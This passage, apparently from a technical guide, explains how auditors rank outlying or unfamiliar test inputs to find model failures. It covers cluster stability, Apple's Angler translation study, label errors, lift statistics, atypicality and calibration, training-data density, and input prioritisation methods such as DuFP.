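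The auditor should therefore check each high-outlier group separately. For each group, they can find the cluster in the new run that overlaps with it most, then divide the number of inputs in both by the number in either. If fifty of the original sixty sentences are in a new cluster with ten others, the overlap is 50/70, or 0.71. A low value may mean that the group was accidental, or that it split into two sensible halves that both still rank near the top.

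The auditor can test HDBSCAN's clusters by repeating the clustering with different values of the minimum cluster size and *min_samples*, or with a random tenth of the inputs left out. Changing the seed is not a useful test because HDBSCAN doesn't use random starting centres.

Changing the embedding is a stricter test, because it can change what the clusters have in common. *One note in three* added a fixed phrase about failure to every description before embedding it, so that the vectors would reflect the type of failure rather than the medical topic. The clusters still matched the audit's existing failure categories poorly. In the median cluster, only 30% of the descriptions shared a category, and the highest share in any cluster was 53%. The paper describes the clusters as groups of similar clinical situations.

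*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) offers an example to follow for such checks, although it grouped whole image collections rather than single inputs. It repeated its distance rankings with three versions of the same image encoder and compared its k-means groups with those from Ward's method and average linkage. It also checked for very small groups and found that dividing the collections into four or more groups always left at least one with only one member.

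Changing the embedding usually changes both the clusters and the outlier scores. To find out which of the two caused a new ranking, the auditor can change each one separately while keeping the original version of the other.

*TopoMap* automatically chooses among combinations of embedding and clustering algorithm. It trains a neural network to predict the cluster of each training input, then measures how well the network distinguishes pairs of clusters on the test inputs. This measurement replaces a person's judgment of whether the clusters look distinct. An auditor still has to read some of the inputs, because the network could learn to separate clusters that differ only in something trivial, such as sentence length.

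Auditors can combine the results of many clustering runs by counting how often each input falls in a high-outlier group. If a sentence falls in such a group in 18 of 20 runs, its place on the review list doesn't depend much on the details of the clustering. A sentence that does so in only three runs may still deserve review if its own outlier score is high, because that score stays the same when the clusters change but the embedding doesn't.

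## How reviewers use the ranked groups

Once an auditor has a ranked list of groups, reviewers still have to read the inputs, work out what went wrong with each, and check whether the groups contain more failures than the rest of the test set. Angler, Apple's tool for machine translation, shows how people work from such a list.

### How Angler builds its list

Robertson and colleagues developed Angler with a product team at Apple, using the team's English-to-Spanish model. Until then, the team had mostly decided what to fix from specific error reports or random samples of users' requests. Angler compares the training data with logged requests from users who agreed to share them. It works as follows:

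1. A network turns each sentence into an embedding of 768 numbers, and UMAP projects the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map.
2. A kernel density estimate, fitted to the map positions of about 47,000 training sentences, gives each logged request a familiarity score.
3. BERTopic, a program that groups texts by subject, sorts the 50,000 least familiar requests into topics, and Angler keeps the 100 largest.
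4. Angler picks 15 sentences at random from each topic and adds any training sentences whose embeddings lie within a distance of 0.6 of at least one of them.

Several of these choices affect what reviewers see. The scores depend on the map, including the distortions from projection. Robertson and colleagues tried about 200 combinations of UMAP settings and chose one that spread the training sentences out while keeping local clusters together. That choice doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar requests stand out. To save time, they calculated the density on a 200-by-200 grid and gave any request outside the grid the value of the nearest cell. Two requests beyond the same edge can therefore have the same score even if one is much farther out. Keeping only the largest topics also favours common subjects, so a small but risky one, such as dialysis, may be left out.

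For each topic, reviewers see the number of requests, the number and share of training sentences, the familiarity of the requests, and an estimate of translation quality called ChrF. ChrF measures how many short character sequences the model's translation shares with a human one. The logged requests have no human translations, so this estimate comes entirely from the training sentences added in the last step. The model has already learned from such sentences and may translate them better than the requests. A topic can therefore have a good ChrF score even though nobody has checked any translations of its requests.

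Reviewers can open a topic to see its most typical words and 100 random sentences with their translations. They can also see when the requests arrived and which application they came from. Alongside the topics, Angler lists sets of sentences that break simple rules. One rule requires the same numbers in the original and the translation, and another flags a translation that contains an offensive word when the original has none. These rules can reveal errors without a human translation, but only errors that someone has written a rule for.

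Robertson and colleagues illustrate the tool's possible use with an imaginary engineer who works on an English-to-Chinese model. She notices a topic about headaches and other health complaints with a ChrF of only 0.39, finds many unfamiliar requests about fever, and sends the topic to human translators. It includes the sentence "The fever burns you out", which the model translates into Chinese as saying that the fever will burn you to death. The engineer doesn't read Chinese, so she could not have found this error herself.

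### What seven practitioners did with the list

Robertson and colleagues then watched seven people from Apple's translation teams use Angler for 45 minutes to an hour each. Three were engineers, and four worked on user experience, in roles such as design and product management. They explored a set of sentences with mismatched numbers and then a topic of their choice. Finally, they had to divide a hypothetical budget of 2,000 sentences for expert translators to evaluate.

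All seven reviewers tended to rank a topic as risky if it had low ChrF, low familiarity and a low share of training sentences. Five began by sorting the table on one or more of these measures, and four of those five also preferred larger topics. Three discussed the uncertainty of the averages, and one noted that a low value is more likely to be noise when the sample is small. Familiarity and the share of training sentences tend to be low together because both reflect how much training data lies near the topic, so low values on all three measures are not three independent warnings.

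None of the participants relied on the numbers alone. When they read the sentences, they found that some topics were mostly spam, fraud, pornography or automated messages. Others had no clear subject, such as one whose main words were "haha", "lol", "so" and "you". One engineer knew from earlier work that keywords could suggest ordinary articles when the texts were fraudulent messages. The participants also disagreed about what deserved attention. One would rather spend money on uses that matched the company's values, such as helping small businesses, than on explicit content, while another thought explicit requests deserved the same treatment as any others.

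Reviewers also considered how much harm a mistake could do. A wrong date could mislead someone who can't read the translation, while an obvious error, such as 1,100 dollars becoming 100, might mainly damage trust in the product. Some preferred to save the translators for complex problems, since simpler ones such as number errors are easy to find with a search pattern. An engineer suggested fixing some number errors by generating more training sentences of the same form. These are good reasons to depart from a ranking by outlier score, which doesn't measure harm or the effort a repair takes.

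Two participants wanted to know the average familiarity over all the requests to help them interpret a topic's score. A familiarity score is a log density, with no natural zero, so a topic average of −8 means little by itself. It would be unusually low if all requests averaged −5, but not if they averaged −7.9. An auditor can print the overall average at the top of the table, along with the average for held-out sentences from the same source as the training data.

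Most participants were reluctant to allocate the 2,000 sentences, even though they considered the task realistic. They had too little time to examine the long list of topics, and many wanted to get more information or divide the topics further first. Their caution was reasonable, because 2,000 sentences spread evenly over 100 topics would leave only 20 for each, too few to rank the topics reliably by failure rate. If the model failed on 10% of the sentences in a topic, a sample of 20 would contain no failures about 12% of the time and four or more about 13% of the time.

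The study shows how practitioners choose what to examine, but it did not test whether the unfamiliar topics contain more bad translations. Robertson and colleagues note that these topics include perfect translations and that many errors lie outside them. They add that sentences with similar meanings may not be equally hard to translate. They suggest a follow-up in which practitioners allocate a real budget and professional translators evaluate the sentences they select. The seven participants could not judge the translations themselves in most cases, since none knew more than a little Spanish.

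### Five outcomes of a review

A reviewer who can judge the output may still find that an unusual input is unrelated to any weakness in the model. The table lists five possible findings, with examples from the translation audit.

| Finding | Example | Is it a failure of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken input | A sentence that lost half its characters when someone copied it | Usually not |
| Input outside the model's task | A request that is already in Spanish | Only if the system should have recognised it |
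| Wrong label | A reference translation that says two tablets instead of one | Depends on the output, judged against a corrected reference |
| Unfamiliar input handled well | A correct translation about a rare metabolic disease | No |
| True failure | A translation that changes the dose in a sentence about dialysis | Yes |

It makes sense for the reviewer to check the input first, then the label, then the output. More than one finding can apply to the same input. For example, the model's translation and the reference may both be wrong. The auditor should decide before the review how to count broken inputs, because handling misspelled or truncated sentences may be part of the model's task if users often send them.

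### Broken and off-topic inputs

Outlier scores can be good at finding inputs that don't belong in a data set. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) presents SelfClean, a method for finding off-topic images, near duplicates and label errors. SelfClean trains a network on the collection without using the labels, then merges the images step by step with single-linkage clustering. Images that join a larger cluster late may be off-topic. SelfClean compares images with the rest of the collection, not with a separate training set.

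Gröger and colleagues asked people to check the 50 highest-ranked images and 50 random ones from each of four collections, for each of the three kinds of problem. The highest-ranked images contained significantly more problems than the random ones in nine of the twelve comparisons.

In a larger test, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (*CleanPatrick*, 2025) had medical crowd workers examine 16,577 photographs of skin conditions. The workers identified 613, about 4%, as off-topic. Some showed laboratory equipment or diagrams, and others were too blurred for diagnosis. Of the 100 images SelfClean ranked highest, 52% were off-topic, about 14 times the rate in the whole collection. SelfClean did less well further down the list, and its AUROC over the entire ranking was 0.67, compared with 0.76 to 0.77 for simpler outlier detectors.

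If a model's outlier scores behave similarly, the top of the review list will contain many broken and off-topic inputs. Reviewers can use these to clean the test set, but a high rate of bad outputs there may be weak evidence of how the model handles valid but unfamiliar inputs.

Deleting everything that looks odd would also remove rare but valid inputs, as Hopkins and colleagues found with their motion-sensor data. Gröger and colleagues distinguish images included by accident from atypical ones that belong in the collection, and warn that SelfClean's candidates may include rare diseases. For test sets, they recommend that a person confirm each problem, that nobody change the labels, and that the developers report how many problems they found. They acknowledge that even this procedure introduces some bias, because people check only the candidates the method proposes.

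An input can also be outside the task because its question has no answer. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit of 1,047 medical calculation questions, each based on a description of a patient. The audit flagged 279 of the recorded answers (26.6%) as probably wrong. Some came from misread facts or faulty scoring rules, but other questions could not be answered from the description. The paper suggests keeping those questions and changing the recorded answer to "not applicable", so that declining to answer would be correct. A model that invents a number would then fail, even if that number matched the old label.

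### Wrong labels and apparent failures

Wrong labels can make a correct output look like a failure. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. They used a model's predicted probabilities to flag labels that were probably wrong, then showed each flagged item (or a random sample of them for the two largest sets) to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

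In ImageNet, the workers accepted 2,524 of the 5,440 flagged labels and rejected 2,916. The rejected labels were not all simple mistakes:

- For 1,428 images, most workers chose the model's suggested label instead.
- For 597 images, most said that both labels applied.
- For 293 images, most said that neither applied.
- For 598 images, no answer had a majority.

Only the first group has an obvious correction. An auditor who marks every case "right" or "wrong" would hide the other three. The pictures with accepted labels also included unusual but valid ones, such as a view of the runway from an aeroplane's cockpit, labelled "aeroplane". A model that misclassifies this picture has failed on an unfamiliar input, and the label needs no correction.

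Label errors can also distort comparisons between groups, because they are often much more common in some groups than in others. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in a collection used to test document classifiers and found that about 10.5% had wrong labels. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. If the test pages have similar rates, a perfect classifier would appear to fail on almost a third of the pages labelled as letters. An auditor who found those pages in a high-outlier group might conclude that the model handles unfamiliar letters badly.

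Wrong labels can also hide failures. The best reported classifier disagrees with the recorded labels on 1.2% of the test pages. If 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the classifier must give the same wrong answer as the label on at least 9.3% of the pages. Reviewers who check a label only when the classifier disagrees with it would miss all of these pages.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit of 15 Arabic test sets. The audit reviewed every question that at least one of several strong models got wrong, and removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions (5.3%). The report acknowledges that this method could not find faults in questions where all the selected models gave the recorded answer. To find such faults, an auditor can also check the labels of those questions, or at least of a random sample of them.

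The rate of faulty test items also depends on the subject. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, which flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 41.5% in medicine. These figures depend on the auditing system's judgement, but they suggest that the labels in a medical group need an especially careful check before reviewers compare its failure rate with that of other groups.

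Even methods designed to find wrong labels can perform poorly. In the skin photographs, crowd workers judged 32% of the diagnoses clearly wrong. The best detection method in *CleanPatrick* had an AUROC of 0.58, and no method's top 100 images contained many more wrong diagnoses than a random selection would. Three dermatologists who reviewed a subset agreed much less about wrong diagnoses than about near duplicates. When inputs are difficult to judge, the auditor should have two or more experts review each one independently and report how often they disagreed.

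### Whether people describe a group correctly

After reading a group, reviewers usually summarise it in a phrase such as "medical sentences". The phrase guides decisions about what data to collect or when to warn users, so it matters whether the model does worse on everything the phrase covers.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran a study with 15 computer science students who had some experience of machine learning. The study used a model that detects objects in photographs. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, had formed groups of similar images on which the model made many errors. A third set of groups, for comparison, consisted of randomly chosen errors. The students did not know which method had produced a group. They looked at 20 images from each group and described a kind of image on which the model underperformed, such as "broccoli on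 pizza".

For each description, Johnson and colleagues then gathered up to 40 new images that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on images of the same object in general. They had enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of these (51%) were correct. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

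Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to be described correctly. For Domino and PlaneSpot, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the algorithms search for errors, so they can select the worst images of a kind the model generally handles well. The students also often disagreed. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the two algorithms' groups.

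Clustering without labels doesn't select for errors in this way, so the result may not carry over fully to outlier groups. But a reviewer can still describe a cluster too broadly. Suppose the model mistranslates many sentences in a cluster about insulin pumps, and the reviewer calls the cluster "medical sentences". That description also covers thousands of sentences about headaches and prescriptions, which the model may translate well.

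The auditor can test a description as Johnson and colleagues did, by collecting new inputs that fit it and measuring the failure rate on them. The new inputs should include familiar ones as well as outliers, since the description covers both. It also helps to have several reviewers describe the group separately. If one writes "insulin pumps" and another writes "instructions with numbers", the auditor can test both descriptions.

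### Checking the list against a random sample

To find out whether the ranking helps, an auditor needs to know how many failures reviewers would find without it. The simplest way is to have reviewers check the selected inputs along with a random sample of the whole test set, including the selected groups. Reviewers should see the sampled and selected inputs mixed together without knowing which are which, because they may look harder for mistakes in inputs they believe are risky.

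The lift is the failure rate among the selected inputs divided by the failure rate in the random sample. If reviewers find 30 failures in 200 selected inputs and 20 in 200 random ones, the rates are 15% and 10%, and the lift is 1.5. This sounds like a clear improvement, but chance could explain it. A standard test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

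Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes, and *p* is the failure rate in the combined samples, which is 50/400 or 12.5%. The difference is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.033, so *z* is about 1.5, below the 1.96 conventionally required for statistical significance. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 13% of the time. An approximate 95% interval for the lift runs from 0.88 to 2.55, so the ranking could be slightly worse than random selection or more than twice as good.

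The formula also assumes that the failures are independent. In a cluster, they often are not, because one mistranslated term can spoil twenty similar sentences. Suppose the 200 selected inputs consist of 20 from each of ten clusters, and the correlation between the outcomes of two inputs in the same cluster is 0.1. The variance of the selected failure rate then increases by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

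The 200 inputs provide about as much information as 69 independent ones, so *z* drops to about 1.1. This correction matters if the auditor wants to know whether high-outlier groups in general contain more failures. If the auditor is asking only about these ten clusters, and the reviewers drew inputs at random from each, variation between clusters does not add uncertainty.

A larger difference can be convincing even with small samples. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for contradictory quality ratings in a collection of language-model responses. Their method flagged 70 pairs of similar responses with very different ratings, and a language model acting as judge confirmed 18 of them as contradictions. The same judge confirmed only 4 of 70 random unflagged pairs, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.002). *Auditing LLM Benchmarks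 with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that 81% of flagged benchmark items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. Both methods were designed to find faulty data, so their results do not show that outlier scores find model failures equally well. They do show that reviewers can measure how useful a flag is by also checking a sample of unflagged items.

The lift also depends on what the auditor counts as a failure. Suppose that 12 of the 30 failures among the selected inputs came from garbled sentences, as did 2 of the 20 in the random sample, and that neither set contained any other garbled sentences. Without them, the selected inputs have 18 failures in 188 (9.6%) and the random sample has 18 in 198 (9.1%), so the lift drops from 1.5 to 1.05. The ranking would then be finding garbled text, and there would be hardly any sign that the model does worse on valid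 unfamiliar sentences. Reporting the lift with and without such broken inputs would show this.

Copies of training data in the test set can also inflate the lift. Larson and Leach found a duplicate or near duplicate in the training set for 35.2% of the test pages in RVL-CDIP. A model may do unusually well on these copies, and few of them get high outlier scores, so they mainly lower the failure rate in the random sample. The auditor can repeat the comparison without the copies.

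A high failure rate in a single group in the first review may also be due to chance. If a model fails on 10% of the inputs in each of ten groups, and reviewers read 20 inputs from each, there is about a 76% chance that they will find four or more failures in at least one group, which is at least twice its true rate. Before reporting such a group as a weakness, the auditor should review new inputs from it and calculate the failure rate from those alone.

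The sample size should depend on the smallest lift that would justify using the ranking. If the failure rate in the random sample is 10% and failures are independent, the auditor needs about 690 inputs in each sample for an 80% chance of detecting a lift of 1.5, but only about 60 in each for a lift of 3. The 2,000 sentences in the Angler exercise would therefore have been too few to measure 100 topics separately. They would have been enough to test whether the rate of bad translations in the unfamiliar topics together was at least 1.5 times the rate in users' requests in general, provided that errors within topics were not strongly correlated.

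## Whether individual outlying inputs are handled worse

Several teams have used labelled test sets to show that models usually fail more often on outlying inputs than on ordinary ones, although the difference can be small. It is less clear whether an outlier score reveals failures that the model's own confidence does not, and most of the evidence comes from classifiers.

### Accuracy and overconfidence on atypical inputs

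In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) sorted test inputs by an outlier score they call atypicality. For a classifier, they used the density under a Gaussian fitted to each class, which gives the same ranking as the class-wise Mahalanobis distance. They divided each test set into five equal groups, from most typical to most atypical, and compared the model's confidence with its accuracy in each group.

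They summarised the comparison as a calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 80 are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, for three image classifiers and for RoBERTa, a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another.

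| Model and data | Most typical fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Most atypical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 14.2 |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 10.1 | 25.7 | 37.1 |

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the calibration error is in the most atypical fifth of images. If the gap between confidence and accuracy there is entirely overconfidence, the network must have misclassified at least 14% of those images, since confidence can't exceed 100%. Scoring images by their average distance to the five nearest training images gave almost the same gap for this group (14.8 points), so the pattern doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption.

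Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as atypicality rose. They give exact figures for the language model Alpaca-7B, which they asked to classify news articles by subject (AG News), film reviews as favourable or not (IMDB), and questions by type of answer (TREC). The outlier score was the prompt's negative log-probability under the model. The last column of the table gives the lift of the most atypical quarter over all four quarters together.

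| Task | Accuracy, most typical quarter | Second | Third | Most atypical quarter | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 68.1% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 58.0% | 1.19 |
| IMDB | 88.7% | 85.1% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 1.37 |
| TREC | 74.4% | 68.0% | 59.2% | 54.4% | 1.27 |

Accuracy falls at every step in all three tasks, but the lifts are modest, and confirming a lift of this size would take a large review. If the overall failure rate were 10%, reviewers would have to read about 1,770 inputs in each sample for an 80% chance of detecting a lift of 1.3.

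Part of the effect may also come from length. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the prompt's total log-probability without dividing it by the number of tokens, so longer texts generally got higher outlier scores. If long reviews are harder to judge, perhaps because they mix praise and complaint, accuracy would fall as the score rose even if unusual wording had no effect. An auditor who uses a language model's probabilities should compare texts of similar length.

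The paper's largest drops in accuracy are for rare classes, not outlying inputs. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes had far fewer training images than others, accuracy was 71.6% for the most common fifth of classes and 11.3% for the rarest. Yuksekgonul and colleagues grouped the images by their true labels, which an auditor doesn't have, so an ordinary picture of a rare animal counts as rare.

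### What the score adds to the model's confidence

An outlier score can correlate with failure without helping an auditor who already knows the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier fails on 5% of the inputs it is confident about and 40% of the rest, regardless of whether they are familiar. If it lacks confidence on 10% of the familiar inputs and 50% of the unfamiliar ones, it fails on 8.5% of the familiar inputs and 22.5% of the unfamiliar ones. The outlier score then correlates with failure, but among inputs with the same confidence, the more unfamiliar ones are no more likely to fail.

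The direct test is to compare inputs that have the same confidence but different outlier scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues divided test inputs into a grid by both measures. Within the same range of confidence, accuracy was lower on atypical inputs, so the score carried information that confidence did not. They report the results as a coloured plot, which shows the direction of the difference more clearly than its size.

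They also prove a theorem about overconfidence, but it doesn't settle this point. The theorem covers logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, on inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero. Under certain conditions, average overconfidence grows with an input's distance from the centre. In the proof, this happens because the classifier tends to give higher probabilities to distant inputs, and its overconfidence grows with those probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't compare near and distant inputs with the same confidence.

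In this simple setting, distant inputs are easier to classify. Suppose the true probability of class A at a point *x* on a line is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), and the classifier has learned a slope of 1.2 where the correct slope is 1. At *x* = 0.5, it predicts class A with 64.6% probability and is right 62.2% of the time. At *x* = 1, it predicts class A with 76.9% probability and is right 73.1% of the time. The overconfidence grows from 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points while the failure rate falls from 38% to 27%. An auditor looking for failures therefore needs to see accuracy by outlier score as well as calibration error.

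Atypicality can also help correct a model's confidence. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a classifier's class scores by one number, which developers choose with labelled data. This changes the probabilities but not the top class. Yuksekgonul and colleagues let the number depend on atypicality and added a constant for each class. For the most atypical fifth of ImageNet images, the calibration error of a ResNet-50 was 7.8 points without correction, 4.9 with temperature scaling and 3.1 with their method. But when they measured atypicality by neighbour distance, the error was 3.9 with temperature scaling and 3.8 with their method. On CIFAR-100, their Gaussian-based correction did slightly worse than temperature scaling in the most atypical fifth (10.9 points against 10.5).

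The corrected version of Alpaca was also more accurate. On AG News, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 71.5% in the most atypical quarter and from 68.1% to 76.0% in the most typical quarter. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute such changes to the constants for each class, which can offset a model's tendency to choose one answer too often. These gains are therefore weak evidence that atypicality itself helps to identify wrong answers.

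### Density of training text around a question

In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) studied whether language models do better on questions that lie in dense regions of their training text. They embedded the questions and the training text with a small general-purpose network and used kernel density estimates. They ran controlled experiments in which they changed the training data, and also observed a model that had already finished training.

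The main controlled experiment used 1,000 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. GPT-4 Turbo wrote three paraphrases of each. Llama 2 7B was then trained on about 100,000 other questions mixed with various combinations of the paraphrases and exact copies. Both the paraphrases and the exact copies made the model more likely to answer the original questions correctly. In a statistical model of the results, an exact copy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.9, which would raise a 60% chance to about 74%.

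Kirchenbauer and colleagues changed the training data themselves, so this is good evidence that added coverage caused the improvement. Density estimates also rose with the added text and predicted both accuracy and perplexity. However, the reported *z* value for density as a predictor of accuracy is about 16,000, which is far larger than right-or-wrong answers to this many questions could produce and probably reflects a numerical problem. The *z* values for exact copies (8.2) and for density as a predictor of perplexity (about −24) are more plausible.

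But a copied test question is an extreme form of coverage, since it can teach the model the answer to that question. Auditors are more often concerned with a subject that the training data barely mention. Another of their experiments came closer to this case by removing training questions on one broad subject at a time, for four subjects with 2,000 to 4,000 questions each. Density around the matching test questions fell as expected, but performance changed little and inconsistently. Removing the mathematics questions had an unusually strong effect on biology.

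The experiment shows that density can change visibly without a visible change in failures. It doesn't show that coverage is unimportant, because the removed questions made up only 2% to 4% of the additional training data, and Llama 2's original training had already covered most of these subjects. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also had to assign subjects to the training questions automatically, by comparing them with the test questions.

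Their largest analysis compared the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with the text it had learned from, divided into about 3.5 billion overlapping passages of 50 words. They examined three sets of queries:

- For 10,000 passages from the training text itself, perplexity was lower where the nearest training passages were more densely packed.
- For MMLU questions, density near the question did not predict the question's perplexity (*p* = 0.95), but the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours did. Both measures predicted the perplexity of the correct answer.
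- For 10,000 questions from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers, both measures predicted the perplexity of the question, but neither predicted that of the reference answer.

Only the perplexity of the answer is relevant to whether the model can do the task, and those results are mixed. A lower perplexity means that the model gave the right answer a higher probability, but it may still have given a wrong answer an even higher one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the effect of density in this analysis as small. They also cite a 2023 paper by Yauney, Reif and Mimno, which concluded that various similarity measures were "not enough to explain performance across benchmarks".

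The direction of the result depended on which training passages they counted. To save time, they estimated density from the 1,000 nearest passages and a random sample of 10,000 others. With the nearest passages alone, denser regions had lower perplexity. With the random sample alone, the trend was noisy and, if anything, denser regions had higher perplexity. They suggest that a text that is close on average to random passages may not be close to any particular passage. In the combined estimate, the nearest passages have a weight of 1,000 divided by 3.5 billion, so the random sample almost entirely determines the result. An auditor with a very large reference set should therefore use distances to near neighbours, or a density estimated from those neighbours alone.

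The choice of embedding seemed to matter less. In small training runs, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also computed densities from Llama 2's own last layer and found no significant difference from the general-purpose network. They did not repeat this comparison on the full training text, where the right neighbours are harder to find among billions of passages.

All the language models in these experiments date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters. The effects could be smaller in current models, which learn from much more text, or they could persist for subjects that remain rare.

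### Ranking inputs by how early they expose errors

In software engineering, test-input prioritisation means ordering unlabelled inputs so that people who label them from the top find the model's errors early. This is close to what an auditor wants, although it ranks single inputs and not clusters. Researchers usually score an ordering by the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the errors) / (*N* · *M*) + 1/(2*N*)

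Here *N* is the number of inputs and *M* the number of errors. If two of ten inputs are errors, in positions 1 and 4, the APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. A random order gives 0.50 on average. The best possible order gives 1 − *M*/(2*N*), or 0.90 in this example, so APFD values from test sets with different failure rates are not directly comparable.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 existing ways of ordering inputs with a new one, DuFP. On CIFAR-10, six versions of surprise adequacy, the family of scores that includes LSA and DSA, had APFDs between 0.50 and 0.53. Sorting by the highest class probability, with the least confident first, gave 0.77. The surprise scores were at a disadvantage because the study applied a coverage rule to them instead of simply sorting the inputs from most to least surprising. The rule divides surprise values into ranges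 and favours inputs from ranges that the list doesn't yet include, so an ordinary input can rank above a very surprising one. The results are a good reason to avoid this rule, but they provide little evidence about the raw scores.

DuFP combines two scores, both based on distances between embeddings. Let *r*₁ be the distance from the test input to its k-th nearest training input in the predicted class, and *r*₂ the corresponding distance for the most probable other class. The value of k grows with the size of the class. With *d* dimensions and *n*₁ and *n*₂ training inputs in the two classes, the scores are

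log ambiguity = *d* · log(*r*₁/*r*₂) + log(*n*₂/*n*₁)

log atypicality = *d* · log *r*₁ + constant

An input is ambiguous when another class is nearly as close as the predicted one, and atypical when the predicted class is far away. Suppose the two classes are equally large. An input at a distance of 0.20 from its predicted class and 0.22 from the other has a ratio of 0.91, while one at distances of 0.80 and 1.60 has a ratio of 0.50. The first is more ambiguous, but the second is more atypical because it is four times as far from its predicted class. A classifier could misclassify either input, but for different reasons.

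DuFP rescales both logarithms from 0 to 1 over the test set and takes a weighted average, normally with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality. The next table compares DuFP with sorting by the highest class probability on the six original test sets. The last two columns give AUROCs for telling errors from correct answers, calculated from the published APFDs as 1 − (1 − APFD − *m*/2)/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the share of inputs the model gets wrong.

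| Test set | Model | Errors | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ResNet-20 | 7.5% | 0.864 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 19.7% | 0.838 | 0.859 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | VGG-16 | 4.6% | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| ImageNet-100 | DeiT | 11.2% | 0.915 | 0.921 |
| AG News | BERT | 6.6% | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | BERT | 1.0% | 0.911 | 0.960 |

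DuFP did better on all six, though only slightly on ImageNet-100 and AG News. Li, Chen and colleagues also tested it on corrupted data, such as blurred images and misspelled text, and on sets in which half the inputs were adversarial examples. It had the best APFD in 14 of the 18 comparisons and the second best in the other four. The largest gains were on the sets with adversarial examples. On the house numbers, for example, confidence had an APFD of 0.50, no better than a random order, and DuFP had 0.66. An audit of ordinary user requests would contain few adversarial examples, so the smaller gains in the table are a better guide to how much DuFP would help.

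These gains don't isolate the effect of atypicality, because DuFP also replaces the classifier's probabilities with a measure of ambiguity based on neighbours. That measure may explain most of the improvement on DBPedia. A version of DATIS, an earlier method that uses neighbours mainly to detect confusion between classes, had an APFD of 0.957 there, against 0.956 for DuFP and 0.907 for confidence.

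Li, Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of atypicality by varying its weight from 0 to 1. As the weight increased, the APFD typically rose and then fell, so a mixture of atypicality and ambiguity did better than either score alone. They conclude that ambiguity is the main signal and that atypicality helps to find some of the errors it misses. This is the most direct evidence that an outlier score can help to find errors once ambiguity is known. But the best weight was small, and for ImageNet-100 they chose only 0.01 by validation. They attribute this to the dataset's many classes, each with few training images, which leave the embedding space sparsely filled.

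How much atypicality affects the ranking depends on the most extreme input in the test set, because that input determines how the scores are rescaled. The weight of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that atypicality accounts for a fifth of the ranking. If log atypicality normally runs from 0 to 10 and one garbled input scores 100, all the ordinary inputs end up between 0 and 0.1, and atypicality has almost no effect on their order. An auditor who copies the method should remove broken inputs first or combine ranks instead of rescaled values.

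DuFP also requires a fixed list of classes. Li, Chen and colleagues note that they can't apply it directly to systems that generate text, since these have no predicted class. For a translation system, an auditor could replace ambiguity with the model's confidence in its translation, and atypicality with an ordinary neighbour distance. The auditor would have to test whether the distance adds anything to the confidence score.

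### Why detecting foreign data is a different task

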